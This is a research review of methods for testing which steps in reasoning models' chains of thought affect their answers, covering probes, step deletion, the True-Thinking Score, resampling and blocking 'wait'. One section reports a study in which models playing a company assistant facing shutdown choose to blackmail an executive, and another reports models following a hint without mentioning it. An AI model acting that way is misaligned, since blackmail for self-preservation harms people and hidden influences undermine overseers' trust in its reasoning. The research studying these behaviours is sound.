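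Probes that Zhang and colleagues trained on mathematics did not transfer well to other subjects, scoring only 56% to 63% on the logic puzzles. Even within mathematics, probes trained on easier problems gave probabilities that were off by 25 to 28 points on the AIME.

A tenth of the way through a piece of the trace, a probe predicted whether the coming answer would be correct with 65% accuracy, compared with 79% at its best. Stopping the trace when the probe rated an answer as very likely correct saved up to 24% of the tokens without lowering accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode whether they are right but fail to use this information. The evidence that they encode it is good, but the probe was trained on thousands of labelled answers, and the model may have no comparable way to read its own hidden states.

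A probe may also succeed partly by recognizing easy questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests this using hidden states from early in the reasoning, before the model has given any answer. Once the comparison controls for question difficulty, these states add little to predictions of success across questions. They still help distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question, which difficulty alone can't explain.

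Probes can also predict *which* answer the model will give. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) compared three ways of finding DeepSeek-R1's and gpt-oss-120b's final answers from part of a trace: a probe, a forced trial answer, and a separate language model that looked for a stated conclusion in the text. On MMLU-Redux, which consists mostly of multiple-choice recall questions, the probe and the trial answer were highly accurate from the start, well before the separate model could find a conclusion. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

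Boppana and colleagues call text "performative" when the model is already confident but keeps writing as though it were undecided. Their results fit the simpler explanation that R1 can answer many MMLU questions without writing a reasoning trace. They also found that reconsiderations and sudden realizations occurred almost only in responses where the probe's prediction changed substantially, which suggests that these passages often reflect real uncertainty. It was less clear whether the prediction changed at the same step as the reconsideration.

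Stopping when the probe's confidence was high saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), using a probe to choose where to stop consistently gave better results than cutting every trace at the same percentage of its length. The advantage was largest on the 2025 AIME, where the traces were longer.

Other probes have different targets. *TERMINATOR* (2026) predicts whether the model's final answer has already appeared in the trace. Training it doesn't require the correct answers, and stopping at a wrong answer doesn't lower accuracy if the model would have ended with that answer anyway. In *DyCon*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) predict how many tokens remain in the trace and treat this number as a measure of how difficult the rest of the problem is. The number may partly reflect the model's habits. If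 a model always checks its answer twice, a probe can learn to predict the length of the second check, whether or not the model needs it.

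## Deleting or altering single steps

A deletion test can isolate one step in the middle of a trace, which a truncation test can't do because it removes everything after a chosen point. Researchers remove one step from a finished trace, keep the others, and make a model answer from the remaining text. If the answer changes, they call the step critical. They then put the step back and delete the next one.

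### How often one deletion changes the answer

Zhai and colleagues deleted 11,549 steps in this way from correct traces by the four models in their truncation study. The answer changed for 80 of 8,507 steps on MATH-500 (0.9%) and for 125 of 3,042 steps on GSM8K (4.1%).

| Model | MATH-500, steps deleted | MATH-500, answer changed | GSM8K, steps deleted | GSM8K, answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
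| DeepSeek-R1 | 743 | 8.3% | 698 | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 2,604 | 0.1% | 1,240 | 3.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,416 | 0.5% | 248 | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 3,744 | 0.2% | 856 | 8.9% |

The totals combine very different results across models. R1 accounts for 62 of the 80 critical steps on MATH-500 but has none on GSM8K, while Qwen3 accounts for 76 of the 125 on GSM8K. Zhai and colleagues suggest that a single step matters less on MATH-500 because the traces are longer, but R1's traces were also longer on MATH-500, and it had more critical steps there. Its 743 steps amount to only about 35 traces of average length, so most of its critical steps could come from a few unusual traces.

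The paper is not entirely clear about which model read the edited traces. According to its methods appendix, the deletion test used the same prompt as the truncation test, in which the model that wrote the trace also gives the answer, except for an added note at the start that one step had been removed. But the results mention "the judge's answer", and the judge in this paper is usually GPT-4o-mini. The original model is the more likely reader, because the paper sometimes calls it a judge too. Either way, the reader could see the question, so, as in the truncation test, it may have worked out some answers itself.

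### How repeated answers hide a step's importance

Even with a perfect reader, the deletion test understates the importance of steps whose content appears elsewhere. In the eight-step example, which finds the remainder when 7^10 is divided by 5, steps 5 to 8 each give the answer, 4, so deleting any one of them doesn't change the result.

To put this more exactly, let v be 1 if the remaining text gives the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The deletion test scores step i as

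v(all steps) − v(all steps except i)

Suppose for simplicity that the text gives the answer as long as at least one of steps 5 to 8 remains. Deleting any one of them leaves v at 1, so each scores 1 − 1 = 0, although deleting all four would lower v to 0. If a model repeats its answer often, every statement of the answer will therefore seem unnecessary, including the calculation that first produced it.

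The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, avoids this. Researchers add the steps one at a time in every possible order and average how much each step raises v. In the example, whichever of the four steps comes first raises v from 0 to 1. Each comes first in a quarter of the orders, so each scores 1/4. But a long trace has too many orders to test them all, so researchers can only estimate the scores.

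The same problem arises in explaining time-series forecasts. *TempShap* (2026) included two equally noisy copies of one signal among a model's inputs. Removing one input at a time captured only about half of the pair's joint value, because the remaining copy made up for the missing one. When the inputs were only weakly correlated, removing them one at a time gave nearly the same result as a method that accounts for copies.

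*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes an attempt to sort the steps in reasoning traces by function. Single steps were deleted, paraphrased or replaced with filler, but no useful pattern emerged. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since the model could still recover the answer from other steps after an important one was changed.

### Why the last few steps are often enough

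Zhai and colleagues also kept only the beginning, the end, the middle or a random selection of steps from 120 correct MATH-500 traces per model. Keeping the end worked best. The last 5% of steps led to the right answer every time for QwQ and at least 96% of the time for R1. Keeping the first half of a trace was less reliable than keeping the last 5%. The middle and random selections fell between the beginning and the end.

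Zhai and colleagues conclude that redundancy is concentrated towards the end of a trace. But the last few steps usually repeat the answer, so a reader given only those steps can copy it, even if the model needed every earlier step to reach it. For example, the last step of R1's 45-step base conversion would probably be enough for a reader, but R1 could not have written it without the other 44.

### The True-Thinking Score

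In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) treat each sentence as a step. They shift the numbers in the step they are testing up or down by 1, 2 or 3 instead of deleting the step. They stop the trace immediately after it, so later repetitions can't supply the answer. They then add the words "The final result is" and measure the probability that the model gives y*, the answer it reached after the full trace.

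They make this comparison twice, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps altered too:

Necessity = P(y* | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(y* | earlier steps intact, step altered)

Sufficiency = P(y* | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(y* | earlier steps altered, step altered)

The *True-Thinking Score* (TTS) is the average size of the two differences:

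TTS = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

Take step 6 of the example, which checks the answer by calculating that 2^10 = 1024 and that 1024 leaves 4. An altered version might give 1026 and a remainder of 2. Suppose the model gives the answer 4 these probabilities:

| | Step 6 intact | Step 6 altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–5 intact | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.04 (necessity) |
| Steps 1–5 altered | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 (sufficiency) |

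The score is ½ × (0.04 + 0.60) = 0.32. Step 6 would look almost useless if judged by necessity alone, because step 5 has already given the answer. But the sufficiency comparison shows that the model can get the answer from step 6 when the earlier steps are wrong.

The formula ignores the sign of each difference, so a step that pushes the model away from its final answer can also score highly. The score measures how much influence a step has, whether good or bad.

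### How many steps are decorative

Zhao and colleagues call a step *decorative* if altering it hardly changes the probability of the model's answer. They counted steps with a score of 0.005 or less, meaning the two differences average at most half a percentage point.

On problems from MATH, the source of MATH-500, nearly 60% of the steps by Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B fell below this threshold. The share was about 35% for Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, though the largest did not have the fewest.

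Very influential steps were rare. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's traces on AIME problems, the average score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. High- and low-scoring steps alternated within the same trace, but later steps tended to score higher.

Zhao and colleagues sorted the low-scoring steps by words and symbols such as "check", "therefore", "let" and equals signs. Most were intermediate calculations, and the rest included checks, restatements, definitions of variables and alternative approaches. Any step with a digit or an equation counted as a calculation unless it fitted a more specific category, and such steps are common in mathematics. Without knowing what share of the steps in each category score low, we can't conclude that calculations are especially likely to be decorative.

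### What altered numbers can miss

A step that mattered can still get a low score, because an altered number can look like a typing error and the model may correct it from the surrounding text. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) predicted that models would recover most easily from a wrongly copied number, because the correct one appears earlier, and least easily from an error repeated through later steps, because the repetitions make the wrong value look right.

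The sufficiency comparison has a different problem when the answer contains no numbers. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, Nemotron3-Nano simplifies an expression to cot x and then checks the result. Altering the check changes the probability of the answer by less than one part in a hundred billion, and they present the check as decorative. But they altered only the numbers in the earlier steps, so "cot x" would still be there for the model to copy, and the comparison can't show whether the check could have supplied the answer by itself.

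When a step had no numbers to change, Zhao and colleagues deleted the whole step. Deleting "Wait, let me check" is quite different from changing a 4 to a 6, so the scores for the two kinds of step are not fully comparable. For commonsense questions, they had GPT-5 write subtly false versions of the steps, such as one saying that train stations, instead of bookstores, are designed to sell books and periodicals. Most steps had low scores on these questions too.

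The threshold also affects the result. Suppose altering a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.999 to 0.991 when the earlier steps are intact, and has no effect when they are altered. The score is 0.004, so the step counts as decorative, even though the chance of a different answer is nine times as high in the first case. Many steps could fall into this range on problems that are easy for the model.

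### Removing many steps together

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether low-scoring steps can go together. They ranked the steps in Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces on MATH problems by score, deleted some of them, and had the model answer from the rest. Accuracy stayed close to its original level when they removed the lowest-scoring half, but fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps. (They also used shortened traces to retrain a model.)

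This is better evidence of redundancy than deleting one step at a time provides. However, the high-scoring steps often came late in the trace, where steps are most likely to state the answer. Removing them may have lowered accuracy mainly because the model could no longer copy the answer.

Removing a random half of the steps would be a useful comparison. In the test by Zhai and colleagues, random selections from a trace did better than beginnings of the same length, and even the first half usually led to the right answer. Removing a random half might therefore also do little harm, which would make the score less useful for choosing what to cut.

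### Making a model use or ignore a step

If the score reflects something inside the model, high- and low-scoring steps should differ in their hidden states. Zhao and colleagues averaged the hidden states at the end of steps that scored at least 0.9 and subtracted the average for steps that scored 0. Using a technique called *steering*, they then added this difference to the hidden states of other steps to make the model use those steps more, or subtracted it to make the model use them less.

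In one test, the model had given the right answer despite an altered step. If steering makes it use that step, it should get the answer wrong. In the other test, the altered step had caused a wrong answer, and steering the opposite way should restore the right one. The table gives the share of answers on MATH problems that changed as predicted, alongside the share for a random change of the same size.

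| Model | Made to use the step | Random change | Made to ignore the step | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.8% | 2.0% | 69.2% | 30.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.0% | 5.0% | 54.2% | 47.9% |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 59.5% | 21.5% | 56.3% | 44.6% |

The effect was strong in the Qwen model, even though the steering direction came from a different set of problems. It was weak in the Llama model, where a random change restored the right answer nearly as often as steering did. All the figures come from whichever layer gave the best result, so they are probably somewhat too high for both.

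Steering could also make a model use its own checks. Zhao and colleagues collected cases in which a model wrote a correct check, did not use it and gave a wrong answer. Steering at the best layer corrected about 51% of these answers, so at least some decorative checks contain information the model could have used.

The experiment also suggests that 0.005 is not a natural dividing line. The steering direction that Zhao and colleagues calculated from steps scoring above 0 but below 0.03 had almost no effect. The model may therefore process these steps much like those that score 0, and a threshold of 0.03 would put more steps in the decorative group.

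### Letting the model continue

A model forced to answer immediately has little chance to notice an altered step. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) instead altered one step, discarded everything after it, and let the model write the rest. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B, an ordinary language model that reasons step by step when asked.

The model's final answer was wrong after 3.9% of the alterations on GSM8K, 22.3% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The last figure is probably too high, because the scoring program rejected some correct answers. In a random sample of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, human reviewers found errors in 24%, compared with 44% under automatic scoring. The order of the three tests by error rate stayed the same.

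The type of alteration mattered much less than the difficulty of the task. Changing numbers led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K but 64.5% on multistep arithmetic problems. MATH is fairly easy for current models, so the share of decorative steps measured on it may overstate the share for problems near the limit of a model's ability.

Jia and Mu also tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which followed altered steps less often, giving wrong answers in 2.7% to 16.8% of cases. But those steps came from the solution the model writes after its reasoning trace, so the result is limited evidence about the trace.

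von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, did alter the traces of reasoning models. The models usually recovered, but irrelevant or misleading insertions could make their traces more than 200% longer. A change to one step can therefore have a large effect on the length of a trace even if the answer stays the same. Neither the deletion test nor the True-Thinking Score measures this.

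### Errors in the first step

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, argue that the first step has the most influence on the final answer. They had R1-Distill-Qwen-7B write 64 traces for each AIME problem from 2024 and 2025, and left out problems that it always or never solved. They ended the first step at the first "alternatively" and made the model answer from that step alone. The full trace reached the correct answer 79.7% of the time when this early answer was right and 39.7% of the time when it was wrong.

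Difficulty explains some of this gap, since models tend to get both the early and final answers right on easy problems. Among problems of similar difficulty, the gap was still 33 to 43 points for this model. For Qwen3-8B, it was only about 5 points. A first step that runs until the first "alternatively" can contain a whole solution, in which case the early answer is the model's first candidate answer.

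Liao and colleagues then altered the beginning of the trace directly. They took the correct solution that a model had written after its trace, removed the formatted final answer and nearby sentences that repeated it, and put the rest at the start of a new trace. In a second version, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. They added "Alternatively" and let the model continue.

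| Model | Loss of accuracy | Right after the altered version | Right after the correct version |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.2 points | 85.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.3 points | 78.7% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.3 points | 74.7% | 100.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 31.0 points | 64.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4 points | 37.0% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.4 points | 46.6% | 96.0% |
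| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.3 points | 28.5% | 94.8% |

Every model did worse after the altered version, and the three largest declined the least. But the altered text is unlike a normal first step. In the printed example, it is a complete geometry solution that ends by adding 100 and 13 to get 103. The experiment therefore measures how often a model accepts a finished solution with a wrong last line. Liao and colleagues did not place the same text later in the trace, so they can't show that errors at the beginning do the most damage.

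The quality of a trace's opening helps predict whether its answer will be correct. Liao and colleagues generated 64 openings of 512 tokens for each problem, had another model score them, and completed only the best 16. The most common answer among these 16 was correct about as often as the most common answer when all 64 were completed, and the method used less than 30% of the tokens. Choosing the best openings raised average accuracy by about 1 to 3 points over 16 unselected traces.

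Studies that alter steps at several positions disagree. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that late errors lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, more than early ones. In four-step solutions to GSM8K problems, a wrong number lowered accuracy by 14.6 points in step 2 and 51.7 points in step 4. However, an appendix gives almost equal losses of 60 to 62 points at steps 2, 3 and 4. The paper reports no result for step 1.

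Jia and Mu found the opposite pattern. Alterations a quarter of the way through led to a wrong answer in 33.5% of cases, compared with 27.4% halfway through and 22.5% at three quarters.

Part of the disagreement may come from how much the model writes after the error. An error in the last step of a short solution may go straight into the answer. An earlier error leaves the model more steps in which to correct the mistake, but also more in which to build on it. Long reasoning traces usually continue after the first candidate answer, so a late error in them may do less harm than one at the end of a four-step solution. Von Recum and colleagues, who altered long traces, also found that models recovered less well from early changes.

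## Regenerating from a chosen sentence

Deleting or altering a step in a finished trace leaves the later steps that depend on it unchanged, so the test can't show what the model would have written without that step. The model might have made the same point in other words, reached the answer another way, or gotten the answer wrong.

In resampling, researchers keep the trace up to a chosen sentence, discard the rest, and let the model write a new ending many times. If the answers are much the same with or without the sentence, the model didn't depend on having written it.

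In the eight-step example, which finds the remainder when 7^10 is divided by 5, step 3 replaces 7 with 2. Deleting only step 3 leaves the later calculations with powers of 2 in place. Resampling from step 3 removes them too, so the model has to make that replacement again or solve the problem without it.

### Counterfactual importance

*Thought Anchors* used this method on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The researchers gave the model 1,000 problems from MATH, ten times each, and chose ten that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. If a model always solves a problem, every ending gives the same answer and no sentence can show an effect. They took one right and one wrong trace for each chosen problem. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences, and the model wrote 100 new endings at each sentence, or roughly 288,000 in all.

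For a sentence S, the researchers compare the answers from endings that follow S with the answers from endings that start just before it. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the share of endings without S that give answer a, and q(a) is the same share for endings with S. The divergence is 0 if p and q are the same.

Often the model replaces S with a sentence T that means the same thing, and such endings reveal little about S. The researchers therefore score how similar S and T are in meaning, and keep only the endings in which the score is below 0.8. This was the median for such pairs, so about half of all replacements count as different. The *counterfactual importance* of S is

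importance(S) = D(p(answer | T differs from S) ‖ p(answer | S))

Suppose that 95 of 100 endings written after step 3 give the right answer, which is 4, and the other 5 give the answer 1. When the model starts just before step 3, it writes the same idea in 60 of 100 endings, and 57 of those are right. In the other 40 it keeps multiplying out or takes another approach, and only 24 are right. Without the filter, we would compare the 81% of all 100 endings that are right with 95% and get a divergence of 0.12. The filter keeps only the 40 endings with a different idea, of which 60% are right, and this raises the divergence to 0.56.

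Like the True-Thinking Score, this measure has no sign, so harmful sentences can score highly too.

### Why plans score higher than calculations

The researchers also ran a truncation test. They cut the trace off after each sentence, forced the model to answer 100 times, and recorded how much each sentence changed the answers. GPT-4o had sorted the sentences into eight categories, and calculations changed the forced answers most. In the resampling test, plans and "uncertainty management", a category that includes backtracking, were the most important, scoring higher than calculations and recalled facts.

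These results are compatible, as invented figures for two steps of the example show.

| Step | Right if made to answer at once, before → after the step | Right if allowed to continue, without → with the step |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Switches to powers of 2 | 30% → 32% | 60% → 95% |
| 5. Calculates the answer | 35% → 99% | 94% → 96% |

Step 3 hardly changes a forced answer because it contains no result, but it starts a calculation that the model almost always completes correctly. By step 5 that calculation is nearly certain to happen, so discarding one version of it makes little difference. The True-Thinking Score is probably too low for plans for the same reason, since it also makes the model answer right after the step.

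A calculation can therefore have low counterfactual importance and still be necessary. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a long multiplication, which a model may do reliably but still has to do. A calculation can be decisive, however, if the model often gets it wrong. In one of the paper's traces, from the non-reasoning model Qwen2.5-7B, the chance of success rose sharply at a calculation that looks routine to a human reader.

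The similarity filter may also lower the scores of calculations. Two lines of arithmetic that differ by one digit look very similar, so the filter could count a wrong calculation as a restatement of the right one and discard the endings that show the effect of the error.

Among the less common categories, sentences that set up or rephrase the problem had moderate to high importance, which is some evidence that restating the problem can affect the answer. But they made up only 2.4% of the sentences and came mostly at the start, when the answer was still uncertain. Self-checking sentences scored low, and statements of the final answer scored lowest.

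### A switch that corrected the answer

In one trace, the model works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It reasons that each of the five digits takes four bits, and by sentence 8 it has the answer 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. As the regeneration point moves from sentence 6 to sentence 12, the share of new endings that reach 19 falls steadily.

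In sentence 13 the model writes "Alternatively" and proposes converting the number to decimal first. The share of continuations that reach the right answer then rises sharply, and this sentence has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Of the five replacements the paper prints for it, only the two that propose converting the whole number lead to the right answer. Forcing an answer right after sentence 13 doesn't reveal its importance, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

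Sentence 13 is both a thought switch and the start of a corrective recheck, since the model had already given 20 as a candidate answer. The model reaches the right answer, 19, in sentence 41, identifies the conflict with 20 and repeats the whole conversion. New endings gave the right answer every time only after sentence 73, so much of this rechecking took place while the model could still have returned to a wrong answer.

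### Evidence from attention

*Thought Anchors* also uses the model's attention to look for important sentences. When a language model writes a token, components called attention heads determine how much it draws on each earlier token. The researchers averaged each head's attention between pairs of sentences at least four sentences apart. Some heads, which they call *receiver heads*, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Those sentences were most often plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks, while calculations received little attention.

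To test whether receiver heads matter, the researchers switched off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads. Accuracy on 32 problems fell from 64.1% to 27.7% when they switched off the strongest receiver heads, and to 37.3% when they switched off other heads in the same layers. With 256 heads switched off, the difference between the two conditions was only about 4 points.

A second experiment blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how much the model's predictions for each later sentence change. This tests a direct effect, whereas the model may attend to a sentence without this affecting its output. However, blocking attention puts the model in an unnatural situation. As *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out, it also removes only one sentence at a time, so repeated content is a problem, as in the deletion test.

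The researchers compared both methods with resampling, this time measuring a sentence's effect on later sentences instead of on the answer. The average rank correlation was 0.22 for receiver heads and 0.20 for blocked attention (0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart). Nearly all the traces showed a positive correlation, so the agreement is probably real. But at a correlation of 0.2, one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other, so attention is a poor guide to how important any single sentence is.

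The methods also give different results for self-checks, which receive a lot of attention but have low counterfactual importance. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) used receiver heads to find influential sentences in a smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Many of them were again planning or self-reflective sentences. This supports the attention pattern but doesn't show that these sentences change the answer.

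### Rechecks after the answer has settled

*Thought Anchors* leaves out the end of each trace, which is its main limitation for studying redundancy. It excludes all sentences after the point where more than 98% of new endings gave the same answer, and many rechecks come after that point. The high scores for backtracking therefore apply to sentences written before the answer was settled, and they don't show that late rechecks matter.

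Including the late sentences wouldn't have settled the question. If nearly all the regenerated endings agree, no sentence can change the answers much, so every late sentence would score close to zero. But those endings still contain any rechecks the model wrote. Resampling compares one continuation with another, so it doesn't show what would happen if the model stopped.

*VERS* (2026) makes that comparison on 387 questions. The model reasoned until four forced answers in a row agreed, then either stopped or continued from the same text. Returning the agreed answer lowered accuracy by 13.7 points compared with continuing. Ending the trace there but letting the model write a normal answer lowered it by 3.9 points, to 49.4%. The loss was larger, 7.1 points, on questions where the agreed answer was wrong, so the later text corrected some errors.

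However, four matching forced answers are much weaker evidence of a settled answer than agreement among 98% of complete endings. Min and colleagues found that forced answers can agree while the model is still working on the problem, so some of the text that *VERS* counts as coming after a settled answer may be part of the original solution.

Resampling can also show what leads a model to recheck. In another trace, the model counts how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It misses one 4 and gets 89 instead of 90. It then writes "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", which raises the chance of each of several later checks by 25 to 32 percentage points. One of the last checks raises the chance of yet another by 43 points, but the trace still ends in a wrong answer.

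### When removed content comes back

Counterfactual importance only requires the sentence that immediately replaces the original to differ from it. If the model skips a check but makes it three sentences later, the answer may not change, and the check will look unimportant.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measure how persistently a sentence's content reappears after resampling. They resample from the chosen sentence and search the new ending for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the match is close enough, they resample again from the matching sentence. A sentence's *resilience* is the number of rounds before its content stops reappearing. They then calculate the sentence's importance using only endings in which its content never reappears, a measure they call *counterfactual++ importance*.

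The researchers also applied this method to a decision instead of a mathematics problem. Four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, played a company's AI assistant that faces shutdown and finds emails revealing an affair by the executive in charge. The researchers studied traces that ended in blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation usually disappeared after one to four rounds of regeneration and had almost no effect on the decision. Ordinary counterfactual importance was about the same for all categories of sentence, but plans scored higher than the others on the new measure.

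The result for plans is partly a product of how the effect is measured, because an ending in which the model never plans to threaten the executive is unlikely to contain a threat, whatever the original sentence contributed. The same problem would arise in mathematics, where endings that never repeat a certain calculation may be the ones in which the model took a different approach or got lost.

Influence can also be spread over many sentences. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 traces in which it followed the hint without mentioning it. They put increasingly long parts of each trace into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue 100 times. The share of continuations that ended in the hinted answer usually rose gradually as these parts got longer. Each sentence in such a trace could score low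 by itself even though the sentences together change the answer.

### The model's own sentences and handwritten ones

Many studies alter a trace by inserting text that the model would probably not have written. Macar and colleagues tested whether this affects the results. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested an alternative. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model or from a different trace by the same model. For comparison, they had the model continue from the same point many times and selected continuations with the intended meaning.

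In the blackmail scenario, the first three kinds of insertion hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. The model's own continuations had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. The table shows what happened in the text immediately after the insertion, both in this scenario and in a similar test on MATH problems. In the remaining cases, the model responded to the sentence but kept its plan.

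| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | MATH: no effect | MATH: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, different trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Model's own continuation | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

The model ignored its own sentences least often in the blackmail scenario and most often on mathematics problems, where the handwritten sentences changed its plan more. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. Handwritten edits can therefore understate a sentence's influence on a decision, but there is less reason to think they do so in mathematics, the subject of most research on redundant steps.

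### Larger models and sampling noise

*Thought Anchors* repeated its resampling test on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and plans and backtracking again scored higher than calculations and recalled facts. Several 2026 studies resampled traces from larger or newer models, but they measured where in a trace the chance of success changes and did not compare the same sentence categories. The evidence that plans rank above calculations in mathematics therefore still comes mainly from two small distilled models.

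Bachmann and colleagues generated 128 endings from each point, using models with up to 70 billion parameters. In 36% of the correct traces by the reasoning model Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME, the chance of success rose sharply within a short stretch. In 18% it fell sharply, often because the model followed an approach that didn't work. They conclude that most of a problem's difficulty lies in a few key steps. Many of these steps are mathematical insights, such as noticing that a problem is symmetrical, and would not necessarily count as plans.

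*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) also compares forced answers with resampling, using four models with up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers generated 16 endings from each of up to 128 points in a trace and plotted the success rate. They then tried to reconstruct this curve from ten points, chosen where the forced answer changed most. On both AIME and GPQA Diamond, these points improved on ten random points by less than a tenth as much as the best ten did. Forced answers were therefore a weak guide to the turning points in newer models too. The true gap between the chosen points and the best ten is probably smaller, because a success rate based on 16 endings is noisy and the best ten partly fit the noise.

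In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) show that much of the apparent change in the answer distribution from one position to the next can be noise. They resampled two 8-billion-parameter models 200 times at each position, and up to 1,000 times on two questions. Most of the small changes visible with fewer endings disappeared, and the distribution was nearly flat or changed slowly except at a few points where it jumped.

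Noise also exaggerates the importance of whichever steps score highest. In *Expanding LLM Reasoning*, Atri and Luo (2026) divided traces into at most 12 segments and restarted the model from each one. In five combinations of model and test set, the best restarting positions beat the average by 14.25 points when they used the same eight endings to select and score the positions. The advantage fell to 4.25 points when they used four endings to select the positions and the other four to score them.

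The 100 endings per sentence in *Thought Anchors* reduce this problem, but the filter sometimes leaves fewer than ten. With ten endings, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 100 endings, so the score of a single sentence can be unreliable. Noise is unlikely to explain why plans score higher on average, though. Noise tends to raise a divergence, and it should raise the scores of calculations most, because the model more often replaces calculations with similar sentences, which leaves fewer endings that pass the filter.

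## Blocking or adding "wait"

In the page-counting trace from *Thought Anchors*, a sentence starting with "Wait" made several later checks more likely. But resampling replaced the whole sentence, so it couldn't show whether the word itself mattered. A reflection marker such as "Wait" may prompt a check that the model would otherwise skip, or it may only introduce a check that the model would have made anyway. To test this, researchers have blocked models from writing such words and have also inserted extra ones.

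### "Wait" before and after the answer becomes likely

In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) distinguish two uses of "wait". They used truncation tests to track the probability of the correct answer along each trace. In traces that reached the correct answer, this probability tended to jump at one point rather than rise smoothly. Before the jump, "wait" usually opened an attempt to revise or extend the reasoning ("Wait, but in this case"), and after it, usually a recheck ("Wait, but let me double-check").

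The early uses look more valuable, but they are identified in hindsight, since any "wait" before a jump counts as early, even one that led nowhere. It is more informative to compare R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained on about 800,000 examples, with s1.1-32B, which was trained on about 1,000. s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many early "waits", but each was only about a quarter as likely to precede a large rise in the probability of the answer. A model can apparently learn to write "wait" without learning when reconsidering would help.

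R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave "Wait" an average probability of 25.8% at the start of a paragraph in wrong traces and 15.4% in right ones. Problem difficulty could explain this difference, as it could for thought switches.

Length matters too. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, sorted 960 traces by a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model into five groups by length. Within each group, hedging words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually" appeared about 0.5 times per 100 words, whether the answer was right or wrong. Repeated calculation differed much more. In the shortest group, there were 14.6 instances per 100 words in wrong traces and 4.9 in right ones. (The count covers any number that recurs at least three times near an arithmetic sign, so it may include numbers that the model was simply using again.)

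### How blocking works

If z_v is the logit, or score, of token *v*, the token's probability is

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Researchers block a token by setting its logit to minus infinity or a very large negative number. This makes its probability zero, or practically zero, and the other probabilities grow in proportion. If "Wait" has a probability of 60%, "So" 30% and "Therefore" 10%, blocking "Wait" raises "So" to 75% and "Therefore" to 25%.

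Step 6 of the eight-step example begins "Wait, let me check: 2^10 = 1024". If the model can't write "wait", it may write "To check, 2^10 = 1024" and carry on as before, or it may skip the check, write "So the remainder is 4" and stop. Blocking the word changes the content of the trace only in the second case.

### Models that lose accuracy and models that don't

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, call their version of blocking NoWait. They picked 17 words to block that were frequent in QwQ-32B's traces, including "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", as well as "but", "now", "other" and "any". They allowed each response up to 32,768 tokens and ran each test five times. The table gives accuracy without and with blocking.

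| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Change in tokens, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | −31% |
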